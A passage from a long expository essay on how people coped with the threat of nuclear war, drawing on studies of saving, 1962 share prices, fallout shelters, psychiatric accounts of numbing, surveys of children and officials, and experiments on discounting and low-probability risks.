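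More likely, fearful countries and thrifty countries differed in other ways that affected saving. In the early 1980s, for example, American tax law encouraged borrowing by letting people deduct the interest, while Japan exempted much of the interest on small savings from tax. Twenty countries are too few to separate influences like these, and Slemrod notes that his results for growth and pensions varied a great deal when he changed which countries or years he included.

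### Comparing individuals

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by comparing people within one country, who face the same tax laws and banks. Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey did both kinds of comparison in 1985. According to Slemrod, they found no consistent relationship between saving and fear of war in national data from several advanced countries. But in an American election survey, among people who saved at all, those who were more afraid of nuclear war saved less. Russett and Lackey trusted the individual data more.

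That survey was not designed to study saving. The abstract of a grant for one that was, listed in the research database Grantome, describes the earlier evidence as supporting the theory, "but not conclusively". Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were also more likely to be drawing on their savings rather than adding to them, less likely to have increased their saving recently, and less likely to plan an increase. These differences remained after they controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

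This is the best evidence that some people acted on their fear. Controlling for psychological characteristics matters because a gloomy person may both expect war and manage money differently for reasons unrelated to the bomb. But the surveys did not follow the same people as their fears changed, so they cannot rule out that people's finances influenced their fear of war instead. Someone who has lost her job and is living on her savings may become more pessimistic about the world, including the chance of war.

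The end of the Cold War offers a rough check on whether fear of nuclear war kept Americans from saving. That fear had declined sharply by the early 1990s, yet American households saved less and less of their income during that decade. Rising share prices made many of them feel richer and probably explain part of the fall in saving, but fear of war cannot have been among the main reasons why Americans saved so little.

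### Share prices in October 1962

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy told Americans on television that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. The next day the Dow Jones average of leading American shares fell by 10.54 points, or just under 2%. According to Time, this was its biggest drop in four months, and shares also fell in London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johannesburg.

Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, studied daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They found two dates in 1962 when the behaviour of American share prices changed abruptly, and one was 23 October. When they extended the data to 1965, the only such date was in June 1962, months before the Cuban missile crisis. American shares fell more on several days that May and June than on 23 October, for reasons that remain unclear. Canadian shares had eleven worse days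 in the period studied, and Mexican shares rose on 23 October. Burdekin and Siklos cite an estimate that American shares lost about 7% in all and recovered most of it by the time Khrushchev backed down.

They argue that the crisis affected the market more than these modest falls suggest, because greater uncertainty went with much larger losses on the worst 1% of trading days. But they measured uncertainty with a statistic that rises when recent share prices have moved in unusually extreme ways, so some link with extreme losses is built in. They still conclude that the market's reaction was small compared with what was at stake.

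Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even, and a 7% fall in share prices seems small by comparison. But share prices could not have reflected a one-in-three chance of annihilation even if every investor had believed in it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a one-in-three chance that everyone will die, and that a share will be worth $100 if the crisis ends peacefully. If everyone dies, any money she has kept will be as useless to her as the share, so her choice matters only if the crisis ends peacefully. She should therefore be willing to pay close to $100 for the share, rather than only $67, unless she can spend the money at once on something she would enjoy more.

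A speculator who expects annihilation is no better placed to push the price down. He could bet on a crash, but as Burdekin and Siklos point out, the war that won him the bet would also kill him. Hardly anyone can spend a life's savings in thirteen days, but over many years people can respond to the danger by saving less and spending more. This makes saving a better test than share prices. Some economists have looked to long-term interest rates for similar signs of what people expect from advanced AI.

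Investors did have reason to react to a war that they might survive, such as an American invasion of Cuba that stayed conventional. The trading on 23 October suggests that many had this kind of war in mind. Time reported that speculators bought gold and that others, anticipating shortages, pushed up the futures prices of sugar, grains, copper, rubber and cotton. Traders could profit from shortages only if people survived to buy the goods. The fall in share prices is therefore some evidence of how likely investors thought a limited war was, but almost no evidence of how likely they thought the end of the world was.

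Investors may underreact to a disaster even when they can expect to benefit from selling. When France faced conquest by Germany in 1940, its main share index had fallen by less than 25% from its peak, according to research that Burdekin and Siklos cite. French investors had good reason to sell, since most of them would survive a defeat and money held abroad would keep some of its value. Perhaps they expected French companies to carry on under occupation, as many did, or could not imagine how bad defeat would be.

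The crisis may also have affected births. Burdekin and Siklos cite a 2017 study by Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang, who found that birth rates rose nine months after the crisis in the American states closest to Cuba. Raschky and Wang suggest that people who think they may soon die care less about the future and more about present pleasures. But the increase in Florida was less than 0.2 births per thousand women, and couples who conceived just after 28 October may have been relieved that the crisis was over.

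### Fallout shelters

A householder who expected war could also build a shelter. Unlike savings, a shelter becomes more valuable to its owner as war becomes more likely, as long as she thinks it will work. In a televised speech in July 1961, Kennedy called for a shelter programme and asked Congress for another $207 million for civil defence, mostly to find, mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings.

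Many people were curious about shelters, but few built them. The historian Kenneth Rose estimates in *One Nation Underground* (2001) that there were no more than about 200,000 private shelters by 1965. The United States then had about 57 million households, so fewer than one in 250 had a shelter. The true number is uncertain because some owners hid their shelters from their neighbours, but even if it were several times larger, only a small share of households would have had one.

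Denial is one possible reason for not building a shelter, but many families had others. Those who rented a flat had nowhere to build. People near the centre of a large city could expect blast and fire to kill them, and a fallout shelter protects mainly against radiation. A father might be at work and his children at school when the attack came. Some owners would have had to decide whether to shut out the family next door. Even people who expected a shelter to work might not have wanted to live in the world after the attack.

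Whether a shelter was worth the money depended mostly on how likely it was to save the family. Suppose a family puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and expects a shelter to last ten years, so they have about a 10% chance of needing it. If they would survive because of the shelter, and die without it, in one war out of ten, it has about a 1% chance of saving them. Many parents would gladly pay several weeks' wages for that. If it would save them in only one war out of a hundred, the chance falls to 0.1%, and they might do better to spend the money on safer tyres or a doctor.

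Polls only partly support the idea that people thought shelters were useless. Slemrod cites a March 1963 Gallup poll in which 89% of Americans put their chances of surviving a nuclear war at 50–50 or less. People who thought they had no chance had no reason to build a shelter, but the 89% also includes people who thought their chances were even and had a great deal to gain from improving them. Cost, inconvenience or the hope that war would not come better explains why someone in that position would not build one, and some of them may well have been avoiding the thought of war.

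Officials whose job was to think about nuclear war also put little money into civil defence. The $207 million that Kennedy requested for it in July 1961 was about 0.4% of that year's defence budget of $47.5 billion. The following year he asked for $695 million, and Congress approved less than a fifth of it. The members who voted this way were paying for thousands of weapons to deter a nuclear attack, so they were hardly ignoring the threat. Many of them thought missiles and bombers would do more to keep Americans alive than shelters would. A householder who trusted deterrence could reasonably decide not to build a shelter.

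## What interviews found among patients, children and officials

Bank records and opinion polls cannot show whether a family trusted deterrence or found nuclear war too painful to think about. From the 1960s onwards, several American psychiatrists argued that this avoidance was common, and that most people seemed calm but were afraid without knowing it. Their evidence came from long conversations, first with atomic bomb survivors and later with patients and schoolchildren.

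### From Hiroshima to the general public

Robert Jay Lifton was in Japan to study young people when he visited Hiroshima in April 1962. He was amazed to find that nobody had made a comprehensive psychological study of the survivors in the seventeen years since the bomb, according to Zwigenberg's *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* (2023). Lifton wanted to know how the bomb had affected their minds. Earlier researchers had questioned survivors for other reasons. The Americans who toured the ruins in 1945 wanted to learn how to protect their own population from a nuclear attack. Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist at Hiroshima University, hoped that the survivors' opinions would help the cause of peace.

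Lifton spent hours with several dozen survivors, including a man who had been trapped under his collapsed house at 13 and could still hear his neighbours screaming (Michigan Public, 2023). Many survivors told him that they had soon stopped feeling anything, although they could see clearly what was happening. He concluded that this numbness had kept them from being overwhelmed, but that in some of them it had lasted for years. He noticed a milder version in himself, as the first interviews shocked him, but within days similar stories affected him less and he could get on with his work. Alexander Leighton, the psychiatrist who led the American survey in Hiroshima in 1945, had also felt first angry and then numb, as if he were trying to keep "a nameless something" shut in a box.

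Lifton published his findings in *Death in Life* (1968) and later applied the idea of psychic numbing to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. In an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* page, he defines it as a "diminished capacity or inclination to feel". He says that Americans sensed from 1945 that the bomb could end the world, and that the hydrogen bomb made this literally possible. They suppressed the knowledge, and the fear remained but "simply became outside of awareness". He thinks this would have happened even if the government had not tried to calm the public. He considers the numbing dangerous because people need some nuclear fear.

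Lifton had a second hypothesis, which Grossmark (1990) tested alongside the first in *Psychological responses to nuclear war*. Lifton believed that people cope with the prospect of death by feeling that something of them will live on through their children, work, religion or nature. A nuclear war could destroy most of these, so he expected people to turn to a fifth source of comfort, intense experience of the present moment. Slemrod's savers, who spend more in the present, do something similar for purely financial reasons.

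Lifton's theory is weakest where it moves from survivors to the general public. Survivors could remember being terrified and then ceasing to feel, but most Americans had no such memory, and people cannot go numb to a fear they never had. Lifton could answer that many of them were frightened as children, crouching under their desks in air-raid drills. Michael Carey, who studied adults' memories of those drills, asked a Hollywood cab driver what role the bomb had in his life. "What role did the sword have in the life of Damocles?" the man replied. But he said this as soon as Carey asked, so he was aware of whatever fear he had.

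### Denial, despair and failures of imagination

Jerome Frank, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Sanity and Survival* (1967) that people tend to deny a threat they cannot remove and get used to a danger that continues for years without harming them. Of these two responses, only denial gives people a reason to avoid reminders of the danger. Frank also wrote that the main obstacle to action was neither apathy nor terror "but simply a feeling of helplessness", a view close to Fiske's.

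The Harvard psychiatrist John Mack and his colleague William Beardslee pointed out how little anyone knew about children's feelings on nuclear weapons, and suggested that adults had made "a kind of compact with ourselves not to know". The student newspaper The Harvard Crimson (1984) quoted this remark as an example of psychiatrists overreaching. A shortage of research can also have more ordinary causes, such as a lack of funding.

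Joanna Macy, a Buddhist scholar and activist, ran workshops for people who despaired about the future. Drawing on them in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983), she argued that people who seem apathetic are often holding back distress because they fear that letting it out would overwhelm them, or that others would think them morbid, ignorant or unpatriotic. People with the second fear may be fully aware of their distress, like a woman who keeps quiet about the bomb at dinner because she does not want to spoil the evening. If many people did this, each could wrongly conclude from the others' silence that nobody else was worried. But most people who came to such workshops were already at least slightly involved in the antinuclear movement, so Macy had little opportunity to find out how many silent people were distressed.

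The German philosopher Günther Anders attributed the missing fear to the limits of imagination rather than to suppression. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he argued that human beings can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine, let alone feel. A person can picture and mourn one death, and perhaps ten, but not a hundred thousand, even though killing a hundred thousand at the press of a button is no harder than killing ten. Anders called this mismatch the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave humans fire. Ordinary utopians imagine things they cannot make, and in his "Theses for the Atomic Age" (1962) he called people "inverted utopians" because they have the opposite problem.

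Lifton's view implies that people already have the fear and need enough safety and support to feel it. Anders thought there was no hidden fear to release, so people had to stretch their imaginations until they became afraid. He urged his readers to have the courage to be frightened, and to frighten their neighbours. That would be poor advice for people who were already numb with fear. Psychologists later tested part of Anders's idea by measuring how concern changes with the number of victims.

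### What children told researchers

Psychiatrists hoped that children would be more candid about nuclear war than adults. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Milton Schwebel asked a large sample of students four questions about nuclear war and fallout shelters, and concluded that they were very worried. Because he had raised the subject himself, he could not tell how often they thought about it unprompted.

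Sibylle Escalona, a psychologist in New York, tried to avoid this problem with questions that mentioned neither war nor politics. She and her colleagues asked children how the world might be different in about ten years, how they would like it to be different, and what three wishes they would make. *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) reports the answers of 311 children aged 10 to 17, collected between the summer of 1962 and February 1963. Children wrote about robots, flying cars and trips to the moon, but 70% also brought up war and peace. One child's entire forecast was "We be dead." Of the children who mentioned war, 35% thought a destructive one very possible.

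Escalona called this a pilot study and declined to generalise from it even to New York City. The wording also mattered, because questions about the future of the world invite answers about world affairs. A child who gives such an answer may still spend most of the day thinking about everyday things.

Research on children resumed in the late 1970s, when Beardslee and Mack surveyed 1,143 students, mostly adolescents, in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore for the American Psychiatric Association. They asked, for example, "What does the word nuclear bring to mind?" and how the threat of nuclear war had affected the students. Many answered with images of death and the end of the world. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, concedes that the schools were not chosen systematically and that the students could see what the researchers were interested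 in. Later researchers listed nuclear war among other worries or asked an open-ended question.

| Place and date | Young people | What researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1982 | More than 16,000 high-school seniors | How often they worried about each of several national problems | 31% of boys worried about nuclear war often, up from 7% in 1976 |
| California, 1983 | 913 aged 11 to 19 | To rate 20 possible worries | Nuclear war came third, after a parent's death and bad grades |
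| Chicago area, 1983–84 | 356 high-school juniors | What problems faced the world | About a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| Finland, early 1980s | 6,851 aged 12 to 18 | Their three main fears | 81% named war |
| Toronto, 1984 | More than 1,000 high-school students | Their three greatest worries | 51% named war or peace |

The Finnish result is striking because the researchers mailed their questions as part of a health survey, and 81% of those contacted replied. But asking people for their main fears prompts them to think of the worst things that could happen, and the answers don't show how often they think about them. The Toronto researchers did ask about frequency, and found that 8% felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day. The Chicago question most resembled the open questions that pollsters ask adults, and it drew the fewest mentions of nuclear issues.

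The best evidence of change comes from the University of Michigan, where Jerald Bachman and his colleagues asked a national sample of American high school seniors the same question every year. Worry rose steeply in the years when détente collapsed and the freeze movement grew. If psychic numbing kept teenagers calm in 1976, it was much less effective by 1982. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, Diamond and Bachman's analysis of these surveys, found that students who worried more tended to oppose unilateral disarmament.

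It is much less clear whether the worry did any harm. Escalona believed that children find it harder to look up to adults when they see them helpless before such a danger, and that adolescents have less reason to grow up if the future seems disastrous. She called the effect "corrosive and malignant". More than twenty years later, Beardslee wrote that no study had yet shown that the nuclear threat caused a serious psychiatric disorder. The most worried students in California scored better than the others on self-esteem and adjustment, and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war.

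### Robert Coles disagrees

In the summer of 1984, the Harvard psychiatrist Robert Coles told scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory that his colleagues had exaggerated children's fear of nuclear war. He objected to researchers who interviewed children the morning after a television drama on the subject and believed them when they said they were frightened. According to The Harvard Crimson, he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each. By contrast, Mack, Beardslee and their colleagues had interviewed 31 Boston adolescents once each, and all 31 said that nuclear weapons affected their lives daily.

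Coles found serious worry about nuclear war mostly in well-off families whose parents were active in the antinuclear movement. Poor Pueblo children in New Mexico were more sceptical of the white world than interested in its weapons. Black children in Roxbury, a poor district of Boston, talked about drugs, drink and a future without work. Coles cared most about how much the bomb mattered compared with everything else in a child's life, and he thought questionnaires were a hopeless way to find out.

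Beardslee answered that Coles's published account did not explain how he had selected the children or how he had described the interviews to them. He also cited Bachman's 1982 data, in which 46% of black high school seniors and 34% of white seniors agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind in their lifetimes. Students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did.

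These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bachman counted how many students agreed with a gloomy statement, and a teenager with little reason to be hopeful about anything might readily agree. Coles listened for what children talked about. Escalona, whose questions let children choose the subject, had found a similar pattern twenty years earlier. War came up in the answers of 39% of the poorest children, 62% of the lower-middle-class ones, 77% of the middle group and all of the upper-middle-class ones. She thought poor children had less "room" for remote dangers because they worried so much about gangs, school grades and jobs. Those who did mention war were at least as pessimistic as the other children.

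Even so, Coles overstated the importance of class. The most pessimistic children in Escalona's study were a small group of poor 12- and 13-year-olds from Harlem, whom she left out of the 39% because they did not fit the pattern. In Toronto, the students who felt daily fear came from poorer families on average, and in Chicago the students who mentioned nuclear issues did not differ from the others in race or class. Coles's point about politically active families has more support. When American and Soviet researchers questioned 293 children at two Soviet summer camps in 1983, almost 90% found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing, and virtually all of them had taken part in official peace education. They were also three times as likely as American children to think that nuclear war could be prevented, so adults had evidently taught them both that it was a danger and that there was hope of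 avoiding it.

Coles's interviews are some evidence against the theory of hidden fear. If numbness protects people from a terror just below the surface, a skilled psychiatrist who sees a child 25 times should uncover some of it, but Coles mostly found other troubles. A defender of the theory could reply that poor children had numbed themselves especially well because they had so much else to bear, but the theory would then fit any child, whether frightened or not.

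### The people who planned for nuclear war

Officials and strategists had to think about nuclear weapons because it was their job. Some were plainly afraid, as Ellsberg showed when he declined his pension. But others spent their careers on nuclear war without showing much distress, and a few researchers set out to learn how.

For *Minds at War* (1988), the psychologist Steven Kull interviewed American defence policymakers to learn why they sought advantages in the number or accuracy of weapons when each side could destroy the other however a war began. They usually gave military reasons first. When he pressed them, many conceded that such advantages would make little difference in a war, but said the United States had to act as if they would because the Soviets, the allies or the public believed it. Kull concluded that the policymakers knew nuclear weapons had changed war but often still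 thought about them as if they were conventional.

This resembles the split between knowledge and feeling that Lifton describes, except that Kull's officials could discuss the contradiction once he pointed it out. A policymaker can have many reasons besides keeping fear at bay to support a missile he considers useless, and these officials were under pressure from allies, rival services and voters. Kull's interviews are therefore better evidence that officials held inconsistent beliefs than that they were suppressing fear.

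Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, became less frightened of nuclear war the more she talked like a defence expert. In the summer of 1984 she attended a workshop on nuclear strategy for college teachers, and then spent about a year among defence experts at a university centre. She described the experience in "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987). The experts called dead civilians "collateral damage" and attacks on cities "countervalue" strikes, and Cohn enjoyed learning to talk this way. The language led her to think as a user of the weapons rather than a victim, and it had few words for what happened to victims. When she went back to ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded.

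Cohn could compare her feelings before and after she learned the language, so she could describe a loss of feeling rather than infer one. She was only one observer, and she arrived critical of the profession. She was also learning deterrence theory, whose arguments could have reassured her, but she did not come away persuaded that the danger was small. Her experience fits an explanation based on attention, because people talking about warheads and silos have little time to think about burned children.

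Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks the problem is overconfidence. In "The unbearable lightness of luck" (2017), he argues that officials and scholars give good management too much credit for keeping past crises from ending in nuclear war. In some of them, as aboard B-59, the outcome did not depend on anyone's control, or depended on control breaking down. An official who overlooks such cases may feel calm simply because he underestimates the probability of war, and more accurate history would help him more than therapy. He may still have a motive for the mistake, since someone running a nuclear arsenal would want to believe that it can be controlled.

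### The researchers' own fears

Fiske's main objection to the clinical accounts is that alarmed researchers too easily assume everyone else is alarmed. The psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House demonstrated this kind of false consensus in 1977 by asking students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought 62% of other students would too, while those who refused thought 67% would refuse.

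Researchers on the nuclear threat were open to this bias, and several also had political commitments. Escalona told her readers that their primary task was social action to prevent a nuclear war. The psychiatric studies of the 1980s came largely from people sympathetic to disarmament. Psychologists had also overestimated the public's fear before. Fiske recalls that soon after 1945 some of them set out to calm people's fear of the bomb, but the effort tapered off because ordinary people were less afraid than the psychologists had expected.

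The objection also applies to calm researchers. The students who refused to wear the board misjudged the others too, and a psychologist who seldom thinks about nuclear war may easily conclude that nobody else does. Beardslee thought the main effect of painful feelings had been to keep researchers away from the subject. A frightened psychiatrist might still be right that the public was afraid, so researchers' motives can't settle the question.

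Coles's more serious complaint was that psychiatrists used the words "denial" and "psychic numbing" to imply that people who were not upset about the bomb were relying on "primitive" psychological defences, unworthy of thoughtful adults. By that reasoning, anyone who was not terrified was ill, and a calm person had no way to show otherwise. Psychiatrists can reply that they routinely infer unconscious feelings from signs such as a recurring dream or a patient changing the subject. That is reasonable when they look for such signs in each person and accept that some people do not have them.

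### Looking for hidden fear

Besides having a faster pulse, people who have suppressed a fear of nuclear war might remember a text on the subject poorly, or become less sure of their own mood after reading it. People without that fear should react much as they would to any other grim topic.

Grossmark tried two such measures on New York college students. He randomly assigned each student one of five versions of an abstract poem, which differed only in the title and its repetition in the poem. The title was "Nuclear War", "War", "Death", "Car Crash" or, for the control group, "Thoughts on life". He then tested how well the students remembered the poem and counted how often they answered a mood checklist with a question mark, meaning they could not say whether they felt that mood. Poor memory of the poem and uncertainty about one's mood would both be signs of numbing.

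The students remembered all four grim poems less well than the control poem, "Thoughts on life", and the nuclear poem had no special effect. On the other measure, readers of "Nuclear War" were less certain of their moods than readers of "Death" and "Car Crash", but more certain than readers of "War" and the control poem. If uncertainty about mood is a sign of numbing, it is hard to see why a poem about life in general should cause more of it than one about nuclear war. The nuclear poem also did not shift students towards living for the moment any more than the others did. Grossmark concluded that the results did not clearly support Lifton's hypotheses and that the idea of numbing needed refining.

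Lifton's supporters could object that an abstract poem is a weak reminder of nuclear war, or that students numb since childhood would not become noticeably more so in a few minutes. The second objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a person who is permanently numb to the bomb would react to the poem in much the same way as one who has never cared about it.

Other researchers used questionnaires. In *The possibility of nuclear war*, a study of 116 adults, people who distanced themselves from the threat reported less distress, and so did those who trusted political leaders. Distancing may have reduced distress, or people who were not upset may have found it easy to keep their distance. The result for trust suggests that some people were calm because they thought competent leaders were handling the problem. People who tried to escape or avoid the problem were more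 distressed, although the researcher had expected them to be less so. Avoidance evidently did not remove their fear. They resemble the frightened public in the clinical accounts, except that they knew they were frightened and could report it.

The psychologist Michael Newcomb developed the Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire, which scores denial separately from fear and concern. Rabow, Hernandez and Newcomb gave it to 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden for *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students* (1990), and the answers grouped in the same way in all three countries. Women scored higher on fear and concern, and men scored higher on denial. Self-reports cannot show whether the men were hiding their fear or had less of it.

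Newcomb also found that people who were more anxious about nuclear war tended to have lower self-esteem, use more drugs and feel less supported by others. In the California study, by contrast, the most worried students were the best adjusted. The two questionnaires may have measured different things, since both an interest in world affairs and a general sense of dread can show up as worry about the bomb. Newcomb's result also does not show that the bomb caused these problems, because unhappy people may worry more about everything.

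A result from Toronto fits Lifton's theory better. The students who said they felt no fear or anxiety expressed the most helplessness and took the least interest in planning their futures. If they had merely been untroubled by the bomb, they should have planned as confidently as anyone. They may have stopped thinking about the future because it frightened them, or they may have been disengaged teenagers who felt powerless and cared little about nuclear war or their careers. To find out, the researchers would have needed to see whether these students reacted physically to the subject, or whether fear emerged over repeated conversations.

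Nobody seems to have made the physical measurements when they would have been most useful. The research that Fiske reviewed in 1986 consisted of surveys, questionnaires and a few experiments, with no recordings of pulse or sweating, although psychologists had used both for decades. Asking people later is a poor substitute. Some adults remember October 1962 as far more terrifying than interviews at the time suggest. Suppressed fear that they later recovered would explain this, but so would having since learned how close war came, because people can easily remember being as frightened as they now think they should have been.

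## Experiments on delay and small probabilities

If most people had no hidden fear of nuclear war, their calm needs another explanation. Laboratory research suggests two: people care less about an outcome the longer they have to wait for it, and they often ignore unlikely outcomes.

Delay does not easily explain why people were calm about a nuclear war that could have begun at any time. A young smoker may care less about the harm from smoking because it usually arrives decades later, whereas a driver faces a very small chance of dying on today's trip. People during the Cold War were mostly in the driver's position, so experiments on rare losses should be more relevant to them than experiments on delay. Delay still matters for people who thought of the war as far off, as many of Thompson's Canadian students and soldiers did.

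### Now or later

Slemrod's savers discount the future at a constant yearly rate, which economists call exponential discounting. At a rate of r, an amount A that arrives after T years is worth this much today:

A / (1 + r)^T

Many psychologists think a hyperbolic formula describes people better:

A / (1 + kT)

A larger k means steeper discounting. Under this formula, value falls quickly over the first few years of waiting and slowly after that. The table shows what four payments are worth today to one person of each kind, with r and k both set at 0.25.

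| Payment | Exponential discounter | Hyperbolic discounter |
|---|---|---|
| $500 now | $500 | $500 |
| $600 in one year | $480 | $480 |
| $500 in five years | $164 | $222 |
| $600 in six years | $157 | $240 |

Both people would take $500 today over $600 next year. If both payments are delayed by five years, the exponential discounter still prefers the $500, but the hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the $600. Once the five years have passed, she will change her mind and take the $500.

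Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, looked for such reversals among 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and people elsewhere chose between similar shares of a typical local income. Discounting appeared in every country. The researchers tested for inconsistencies, including the reversal in the table, and 54% of participants showed at least one. Individuals within a country differed from one another much more than countries did. The money was hypothetical, and the researchers recruited mostly online, so their participants tended to be younger and better educated than average.

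The most common inconsistency was to discount gains more than losses, which 40% of participants did. These participants preferred receiving $500 now to receiving $550 in a year, but also preferred paying $500 now to paying $550 in a year. A nuclear war is a loss, so people probably neglect a future war less than their impatience to receive money would suggest.

Much of the risk would also still matter to someone who discounted the future steeply. Suppose a woman with 40 years to live discounts at 10% a year. A war certain to come in 40 years would matter only 2% as much to her as a war today. But if the risk is 1% every year, some of it always lies in the year ahead. Her chance of war over the 40 years is about 33%, and after discounting it would matter to her about as much as a 10% chance of war today, which would frighten most people.

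Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that hyperbolic discounting can be the right response to a constant risk of unknown size. The longer a person survives, the more likely it is that the risk was low all along, so each further year of waiting should worry her less. If her initial uncertainty about the risk follows an exponential distribution with mean k, her chance of surviving T years is 1 / (1 + kT). Ruggeri and colleagues did not test risk separately from delay, and they found the steepest discounting of gains in countries with very high inflation. Some of the impatience they measured may therefore have been sensible doubt about what the later payment would be worth.

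### Events that seem far away

According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think more abstractly about events that are psychologically distant. An event can seem distant in time, in place, in likelihood or in relation to oneself. A guest invited to a wedding next year thinks about love and celebration. The day before the wedding, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

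In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) used this theory to help explain why climate change alarmed so few people. She argued that abstract thoughts, unlike concrete ones, mostly come without feelings attached. The same reasoning would apply to a war that seemed unlikely and nobody had experienced. It would also fit Fiske's finding that Americans described nuclear war mostly in abstractions.

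The early experiments seemed to support the theory strongly. In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine everyday activities taking place either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between an abstract and a concrete description of each. For "making a list", the choices were "getting organized" and "writing things down". Distance in time shifted the answers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of study. In 2006 a similar experiment on physical distance found an effect of 0.55.

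*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports repeats of both experiments and similar new ones on social distance and likelihood. In total, 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Distance in time now had an effect size of 0.08. People who imagined next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than people who imagined a nearer time. The effects of place (0.04) and likelihood (0.03) were too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers allowed for the abstract descriptions also being more flattering.

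Other checks have also found little support for construal level theory. Calderon and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the older literature that corrected for journals' preference for positive results and found an average effect near zero. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reported that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate when repeated with samples two and a half times as large as the originals.

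Calderon and colleagues published their study in a journal in April 2026, and defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that the instructions made the distances weak or confusing. Their reanalysis and new experiment both show an effect of distance in time. Inattention probably explains little, because the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues left out everyone who had failed a comprehension question. But the Calderon study used a single questionnaire, which captures only one kind of abstract thinking. Even if the defenders are right about time, the theory can explain calm about a war that could have come on any day only if likelihood also has an effect, and the evidence for that is now very weak.

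### When a small chance counts too much, and when it counts for nothing

A person can misjudge how likely an event is, as Lichtenstein and colleagues found with causes of death. She can also know the probability and give it too much or too little weight when she decides what to do. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes this second step. In their 1992 version, a loss with probability p affects a decision as if its probability were:

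p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

They estimated g at about 0.69 for losses. At that value, people weigh a 1% chance of losing money as if it were 4%, and a 99% chance as if it were 95%.

Dread can flatten the curve much further. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this probability neglect and argue that it leads people to overreact to small but frightening risks. On this evidence, we would expect Americans to have worried too much about nuclear war.

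Experiments on insurance suggest the opposite. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes a game in which people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five natural hazards. Each policy cost $500, and each hazard had an expected loss of $495.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
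| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

Two-thirds of players did not insure against the rarest loss, even though they would have lost the farm if it happened. Some may have treated insurance as an investment and wanted a policy that was likely to pay out.

The two sets of results probably differ because of how much attention people gave the unlikely outcome. Someone choosing between two simple gambles looks at every outcome, and Weber suggests that people give an unlikely one extra weight simply because they spend about as long thinking about it as about a likely one. A player running a whole farm has many other decisions to make and can ignore a remote danger altogether. Slovic and his colleagues argue that people have to ignore most dangers, since anyone who worried about every falling lift and bursting dam would have no time for anything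 else. Kahneman and Tversky had noticed in 1979 that people tend either to ignore a highly unlikely event or to give it too much weight, so someone who does pay attention to a danger may well overreact to it.

Worrying more about one danger can also make people worry less about another. In an experiment Weber describes, Argentine farmers who received an unfavourable seasonal forecast became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

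People also find it hard to tell one small probability from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could judge which plants were safer. The researchers concluded that people needed a good deal of context to do so. It helped to describe other situations whose risks the participants already had some feeling for, so that they could compare the plant's risk with those. Few people know whether to be alarmed by a 1% annual risk of nuclear war. It may help to tell them that this is over 40 times an American's annual risk of dying in a car in the 1970s.

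### One trip or forty thousand

Slovic and his colleagues drew this figure for cars from a puzzle about seat belts. Most American motorists knew that belts saved lives, but few wore them. The researchers estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death, which most drivers could reasonably ignore. Each safe journey also rewarded the driver who had not bothered to buckle up. But an American who made 800 trips a year for 50 years would make 40,000 of them, and the risk of a fatal accident over all those trips was:

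1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000

This is about 1%. The chance of at least one disabling injury was about one in three.

The researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip figures or the lifetime ones. Of the 41 who saw the single-trip figures, four (about 10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear one more often. A law requiring seat belts or air bags was supported by 54% of the first group and 78% of the second.

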